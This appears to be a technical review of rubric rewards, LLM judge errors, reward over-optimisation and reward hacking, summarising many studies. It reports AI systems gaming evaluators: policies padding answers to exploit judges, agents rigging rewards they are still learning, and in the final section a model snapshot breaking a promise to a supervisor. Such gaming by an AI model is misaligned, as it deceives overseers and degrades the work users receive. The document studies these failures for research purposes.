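| Says that the Sun lights half of the Moon | 3 | yes | yes |
| Names at least four phases | 2 | no | yes |
| Gives the length of the cycle | 1 | no | yes |
| Wanders off the topic | −1 | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

B gets full marks but answers the question incorrectly. It attributes the Moon's phases to Earth's shadow, which actually causes lunar eclipses. The judge scored B correctly, since B meets every criterion, but the rubric has no criterion that penalizes this error. If it had one with a weight of −4, A would score 11/14 (0.79) and B would score 10/14 (0.71).

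The judge can also make errors that a longer rubric would not fix. If an answer named only three phases and the judge counted four, the answer would score 0.2 too high.

Rubrics are popular partly because they can work better than a single score. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reward model averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. When trained instead with rubrics that the same model had been prompted to write, it averaged 70.1.

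### When the judge accepts too much

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their May 2026 study to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with ready-made rubrics. In each field they ran the training twice and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

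During training, they regularly gave the policy's responses to a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in marks came from the judging. The main measure is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier.

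| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no clear trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no clear trend |

By the end of training, the whole panel considered about two thirds of the credit the medical policy was newly getting to be undeserved, even though 83% agreement may look acceptable for a cheap judge. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

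The results were similar on HealthBench, which uses doctors' rubrics. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The judge gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often: it accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

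Fan and Yoon tested whether a judge model still gives credit for a criterion after the content that earned it is removed. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of this credit may have been deserved, because some deletions may have been incomplete. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, so for GPT-4o-mini the required content made a difference of only 11 percentage points. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. A criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response includes a statement that guidelines differ between regions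 but doesn't ask where the patient lives, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study also makes mistakes. They compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) about 80, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) about 75. The panel was clearly better than the weak judge but no better than the strong one, so some of the credit it rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved.

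The study also describes a warning signal that doesn't need the panel. The policy writes answers when shown the rubric, and the signal is how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's marks peaked, so it can be used to decide when to stop training. But the signal treats the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

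### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained under the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both from 1 to 7:

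| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and made more claims, including more false ones. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. Even a rubric writer who can list what a good answer should mention can't list every way an answer might mislead.

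When judging without rubrics, the models were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That may be good advice, but it favours the original model in this comparison. No person compared the answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once. The fall in conciseness is too large to blame on the instructions, but the fall in overall quality, about one point out of seven, is less certain.

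Both faults contributed to the decline in quality. One panel member's ratings of overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. The better judge prevented more than half of the decline, and the rest most plausibly came from the rubrics.

### Tightening the judge and the wording

MetaRubric, published in October 2026, mainly tries to stop the judge from giving credit for content that isn't in the response. For every criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, a response that never asks should get 0 on the second score, and so 0 for the criterion, even if the other two scores are high.

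Training also pauses at intervals to adjust the rubric. Each adjustment gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails. A language model also reads some of the policy's responses and rewrites criteria that turned out to be ambiguous, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must keep the original requirement and bring the judge's verdicts on 20 other cases closer to those of a "reference panel".

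In the HealthBench configuration Fan and Yoon describe, the training judge, rewriter, reviewer and reference panel are all GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. An accepted revision therefore makes the model agree more with itself, which can remove an ambiguity but cannot correct a misreading the model makes every time.

The best evidence comes from PubMedQA, a set of 500 biomedical test questions with expert answers of yes, no or maybe, so scoring involves no judge. Compared with ordinary GRPO, MetaRubric raised the accuracy of three small models by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points. But its lead over the best GRPO variants that left the rubric unchanged was only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Those gaps are within the margin of error for 500 questions, and each model was trained once. On HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult cases in HealthBench, switching off the evidence checks lowered the score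 by 1.2 points and freezing the rubric lowered it by 3.2. Both parts seem to help, but test scores are only indirect evidence of whether the policy gets less credit for things it did not write.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before training. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model has written for the prompt. An attacker agent then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the task. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia passes. A second agent, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the criteria until the bad answer loses marks, and a fourth reviews the change. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

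Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose between two answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine test sets, the original rubrics chose correctly 70.1% of the time, the repaired ones 77.1%, and the best competing method 74.0%. Most of the gain from repair depended on having the attacker write out the bad answer. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, with 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

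Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. The correction matters because padding answers is the most obvious way to exploit a rubric. But unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not track the training reward alongside an independent score, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The model that judged the final answers, GPT-4.1, is also closely related to the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

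All the agents that write, attack and repair a rubric run on the same language model. If that model had learned that Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon, the attacker would not flag this as a flaw, and the second agent would not confirm it. The agents are also given only the prompt, so they can find mistakes that any informed reader would object to, but cannot discover that a particular designer wants short answers.

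### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), from a different team at Scale AI, leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of the criteria at every training step, typically 30% to 50%. It scores all responses to a prompt on the criteria that remain. The researchers reason that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of prompts, so a policy can collect those points each time by opening every answer with a tidy list. If the criterion is often missing, the trick earns points less reliably.

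The mathematics is simple if each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$. Suppose a response is ahead of its group by an amount $d_k$ on criterion $k$. Its average lead, before any rescaling, is $(1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k$, so on average dropout only shrinks all leads alike. The variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, a response that leads by 1 on a single criterion of weight 4 has an average lead of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that leads by 1 on four criteria of weight 1 has the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1, so broad improvements give a steadier signal than narrow ones. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

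GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much, was used to check the models. With no criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. Removing half the criteria left the peak Sonnet score about the same, at 31.5%, but raised the average Sonnet score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. In science, it raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

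Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the medical run at its peak would have given a better model than training on with dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. The benefit is still worthwhile, because dropout takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. But dropout cannot supply a criterion missing from the rubric, and the stronger judge also marked by rubric, so we learn little from the experiment about omissions.

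### Training the rubric writer against the policy

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, go furthest in automating the rubric. They object that a fixed rubric stops separating good answers from better ones once the policy meets most of it. In their method, published in June 2026, one copy of a small model writes answers and another copy writes several rubrics for the same prompt. A judge scores every answer on every rubric, and both copies learn at each step. The answer writer tries to raise its average score. The rubric writer earns four rewards with equal weights:

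- the spread of the scores that its rubric gives to the answers;
- the variety of its criteria;
- the similarity of its rubric to one written in advance, here by HealthBench's doctors;
- the improvement, measured on the doctors' rubric, when the policy revises its answers with the new rubric as a guide.

The spread is a standard deviation, so it doesn't show which answer scored higher. A rubric that gives a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.3 has the same spread as one that reverses those scores. Only the two rewards tied to the doctors' rubrics push the writer towards rubrics that put the answers in the right order.

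An experiment without those two rewards shows how much they matter. The table gives scores for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first two columns show the percentage of available points it earned on medical rubrics, and the last shows the percentage of instructions it followed completely on a general benchmark.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
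| Doctors' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without doctors' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the doctors' rubrics, the model improved on the benchmark closest to its training data and got much worse on the other two. Ding and colleagues call this version's gains meaningful, but a designer who considered all three benchmarks would probably keep the untrained model.

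The full method's results look strong, but a major limitation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge, its test scores on the rubrics would also have risen, and the evaluation would not have revealed the divergence that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The trained rubric writer was not a good judge of quality by itself. Its rubrics picked the better of two answers 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% before training and about 50% for random guessing.

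RACE, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses no outside rubrics. It saves pairs of answers that the current rubric could barely tell apart, and rewards the rubric writer for a new rubric that widens the gap while keeping the same order. If the old rubric scored a padded answer 0.02 above a sound one, the writer earns the full reward for a rubric that scores the padded answer 0.05 higher. If the two answers were tied, a fixed rule decides which counts as better. RACE still averaged 73.0 on benchmarks that mostly have known answers, compared with 71.3 for the strongest alternative. The old rubric's order may be right often enough in mathematics and general knowledge for the method to work. Those benchmarks would not show whether the answers had become longer or more flattering.

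Rubric Dropout gives another reason to be careful with spread as a goal. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. Late in training, the policy scored 27.0% on the medical task with this method, lower than with the plain fixed rubric. They suspect the method concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

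### Where human judgment enters

| Method | What makes a rubric count as better | Human judgment about answers supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | Wider spread, more variety, closeness to the doctors' rubrics and better revisions under them | Doctors' rubrics |
| MetaRubric | Closer agreement with the same model's separate reading of the original criteria | Doctors' rubrics on HealthBench, expert answers on PubMedQA |
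| RubricArmor | Catching a flaw that another agent confirms | None, only the prompt |
| RACE | A wider gap in the order that the old rubric gave | None, only the prompt |

Rubric Dropout is not in the table because it never changes the rubric. In all five methods, no person judges an answer or approves a criterion once the process has started. Doctors' rubrics are a valuable reference point, but the doctors wrote them before the policy existed and could not foresee what it would learn to do.

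Anyone who read a few of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers from before and after training would have noticed some of the damage, because the answers had nearly tripled in length. The false claims are harder to find because a doctor has to spend time checking each answer, and the longer answers contain more to check.

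## Why does a reward that looks accurate fail once it is optimised?

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts before training, but the answers still got worse. People usually check a learned reward this way, by comparing its scores with trusted ones on existing behaviour. Training then finds higher-scoring behaviour, much of it new. The reward has to be accurate on that new behaviour too, which is much harder.

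### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is completely safe to optimise one reward in place of another. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

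and unhackable if there are none. With an unhackable pair, a change of policy that raises one return may leave the other where it was, but it never lowers it.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Consider three policies:

| Rooms the robot cleans | Training reward | Value to the owner |
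|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards don't put any two rows in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable on these three policies, even though the owner values the attic and the kitchen equally and the training reward scores them differently. The pair is also unhackable on all eight combinations of rooms. If the training reward counted only the attic, the pair would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers.

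If the robot instead tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, this policy is worth 0.5 on average under both rewards. Adding it makes the pair of rewards hackable, because it scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under the training reward (0.5 against 0) but lower under the owner's (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Across all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The same is true if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

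The reason is geometric. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted, and call this count $F_\pi(s,a)$. The expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is a direction in which the return rises at a constant rate. If one return rises to the north and another to the north-east, a step west-north-west raises the first and lowers the second. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, and if policies can vary continuously, some policy lies at the end of it. A finite list may have no policy there. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite list of policies with different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

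The finite case has limited relevance to neural networks, which usually output probabilities that training adjusts in small steps. Potential-based shaping with the final potential set to zero passes the test because it preserves the ranking of policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. The definition also counts harmless pairs, in which a policy with a low training reward would serve the intended goal very well. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable reward may therefore still work well for a given amount of training.

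Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best treated as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than specifications to optimise. The reward helps find a policy in a controlled setting, and people validate the policy itself before using it. The outer loops described earlier already treat rewards this way. But the score that validates a policy is usually a number computed from its behaviour, so the same theorem can apply to the score and the intended goal. An outer loop that selects hundreds of policies by a score is optimising that score, so its results need a further check that the loop hasn't used for selection.

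### A small error before training, a large one after

The theorem does not show how bad the conflict will be. Even a reward with a tiny error can do more than tiny damage, because developers measure the error as an average over their data, and training changes which behaviour occurs.

Suppose a reward model scores a language model's answers between 0 and 1. On ordinary answers it is off by 0.01, and the best of them deserve 0.9. One answer in 10,000 is of an odd kind, such as a page of confident references to articles that do not exist. These answers deserve 0, and the reward model gives them 1. The average error is

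$$0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 1 \approx 0.0101$$

A test on 1,000 fresh answers would include no odd ones about 90% of the time, and the developer would then measure an error of 0.01. A policy that maximises the score, however, produces only odd answers. Their average error is 1, and their true reward is 0.9 lower than that of the best ordinary answers. Fluri and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret means the loss compared with the best available policy.

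A low average error on the data also limits the error after training if the policy stays close to the data. If training makes no answer more than $c$ times as likely as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of $c$. If no probability more than doubles, for instance, the average error is at most 0.0202. In the example, training makes the odd answers 10,000 times as likely, so the bound allows a much larger error.

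Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. The divergence is $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ for the policy that gives only odd answers, in their old proportions.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same mechanism behind many real cases, in which strong optimisation moves the policy to outputs that were rare in the data used to learn the reward. Surface features can dominate the score for such outputs.

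### The curve that rises and then falls

Tracing this decline with human judgments would take a huge number of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to measure how good the answers had really become.

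They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both are fitted, and their values differ between the two methods. If $\alpha$ were 0.6 and $\beta$ 0.1, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 3$ with a gain of 0.9, and by $d = 6$ the gain would be back to zero. Meanwhile the small model's score keeps climbing, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

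Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Sampling on this scale finds rare failures. The odd answers in the example above would appear in about 10% of batches of 1,000, but in nearly every batch of 60,000.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing high scores then partly means choosing lucky noise, and each extra point of score brings only

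$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of real improvement. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. Progress is slower than it looks, but it never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers that lie outside the reward model's training data. A learned preference for longer answers, for instance, can persist past the point where more length helps.

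Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep the policy near its starting point, worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. This result may depend on the training settings.

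The gold model is also the experiment's main limitation. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If people approve of a simulated hand that only appears to grasp an object, that behaviour would score as a success on a curve of this kind.

### What later work adds to the curve

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these algorithms too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

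Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation treats training as a selection problem. The expected best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, so the gain can be about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about the rest, so the data cannot support a gain of more than about $\sqrt{2 \ln (2M)}$. The smaller limit bounds the gain, so a KL budget well below $\ln M$ wastes data and one well above it risks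 over-optimisation.

The returns on data diminish sharply. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the larger set would raise it by less than 3%.

The test trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while growth with $\ln M$ explained 99.0% and growth with $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. Only the two larger reward models gave clear evidence against growth with $\ln M$.

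Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. They located each peak with the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. A developer can therefore use the rule as a guide to how the budget should grow with the data, but not to predict where a particular run will start to decline.

There is surprisingly little evidence on larger policies. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this result alongside experiments with handwritten rewards by Alexander Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents often earned more training reward and less true reward. Both findings can be right, because a fixed KL distance may allow the same amount of exploitation at either size, while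 a more capable agent also finds exploits that a weaker one never reaches. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if models became able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do.

### A reward that works for only one agent

Researchers often train a reward model and an agent together. The reward model learns from comparisons of clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on the updated reward. Researchers then judge the reward by how well that agent does. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored that agent by the true reward, which they knew because they had used it to generate the comparisons.

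On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the first agent trained longer, it did better but the new agents did worse. Each setting had ten learned rewards and five new agents per reward, so chance in a few runs is unlikely to explain the result.

The clips being compared may explain this. When the first agent trained for 8 million steps in total, almost all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. A new agent begins by flailing, and a reward model that has seen mostly good running has little basis for telling one kind of flailing from another. This is McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, and in small grid worlds the extra training had no clear effect.

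A simpler task showed how the failure arose. It had an inner and an outer room connected by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons hardly covered the outer room, and some learned rewards had spurious peaks there that were higher than anything in the inner room. These peaks did not harm the first agent, but some new agents went straight to one and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models shrank the peaks, because the models rarely erred in the same place, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agent, so judging the reward by that agent would have missed the improvement.

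This explains why the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, did carry over to new agents. Their outer loop started each lifetime with a new random policy, so the reward had to work for untrained agents. McKinney and colleagues' test is an easy way to catch a reward that depends on its first agent, at least in simulation. Passing the test doesn't prove that a reward is sound, because a new agent may fail to find an exploit. The test also needs a trusted score for the new agent, and McKinney and colleagues used only simple tasks and simulated preferences. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had earlier seen new agents fail in the same way in Atari games, though the cause there may have been different.

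### When the agent can influence what it learns

An obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's current behaviour and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$, provided that the coefficients stay the same in every round. They did not test this prediction.

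An agent can try to influence a reward that is still being learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that acts and learns its reward in the same episode. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as the goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1.

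Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest final reward asks the mother, and so in effect chooses the goal instead of learning it. Now deduct a point for asking the mother, whatever the career. Asking her still scores higher, with 9 points against 1 for asking the father. But if the goal were fixed in advance, asking the father would score higher, by 10 points to 9 if the goal were banker and by 1 to 0 if it were doctor. The child loses a point that neither goal justifies losing, in order to end up with the easier goal.

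Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the reward it expects to learn. In symbols, with $h$ for the full record of an episode,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. They prove that this rules out sacrifices like the child's. It does not rule out all manipulation, though. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the two rewards but not the sides. The chance of a reward for a white win is one half with or without the button, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

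The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the world fix the reward and the agent's actions can only reveal it. This holds if the parents always agree. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any process uninfluenceable, which is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by forging them if it must instead follow the instructions that would have been there if nobody had switched it on.

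The experiment uses a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. In the modified version, the correct goal is whatever the mother would say, and the last two columns show both agents' scores against that goal.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own account | Its real reward | Modified agent |
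|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent in effect already has the answer and avoids asking for it. Until it asks, its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers, and half of the banker's 10 points is more than the doctor's 1.

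The agents in these experiments know how each parent will answer, or at least the odds, and the mother's answer is correct by definition. The experiments therefore show what a good planner would do under such a rule, not how often real systems do it. Ordinary training of language models is less exposed to this problem, because each answer is usually scored by a reward model that is fixed at the time, and influencing the next version doesn't raise that score. An agent that acts for a long time while people keep correcting its reward is closer to the child's situation. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to keep correcting the reward has to accept some of that risk.

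### What hacking does to the trained model

Training on a flawed reward can produce a policy that does its task badly, and it may also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that rewarding a model for hacking its coding tasks led to misaligned behaviour in situations outside that training. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, a lesson that applies wherever there is an evaluator. Developers can weaken the effect with inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to permit the hack, but later work found that this can still have unwanted effects.

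An experiment that deliberately rewards hacking can show that the harm can spread, but not how often it does in training where developers fix the hacks they notice. Bad behaviour alone also doesn't show whether the model is following the evaluator or has learned a broader disregard for instructions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the first possibility directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike, so ordinary scores cannot distinguish them.

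Their method changes the belief and leaves everything else alone, as far as possible. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If $p_1$ is the share of programs in a given style from the copy that believes the grader likes it, and $p_2$ the share from the copy that believes users do, the measure is

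$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model's answers favour the grader's preferences. The documents must describe two parties with conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model given only documents about the grader's taste tended to answer as if everyone else shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test and adjust its answers.

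The team first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

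They then applied it to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader's style over that of users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training, while its preferences among those other three changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets and doubtful on others.

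Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but the task turned out to require it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
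|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so the drop to 9% is striking. A belief about the grader was enough to make the model keep its word, even though the same documents said that leadership preferred a finished task. This kind of honesty would probably not last if the model's belief about the grader changed. Byrnes's argument that a penalty for lying teaches a model not to get caught implies much the same.

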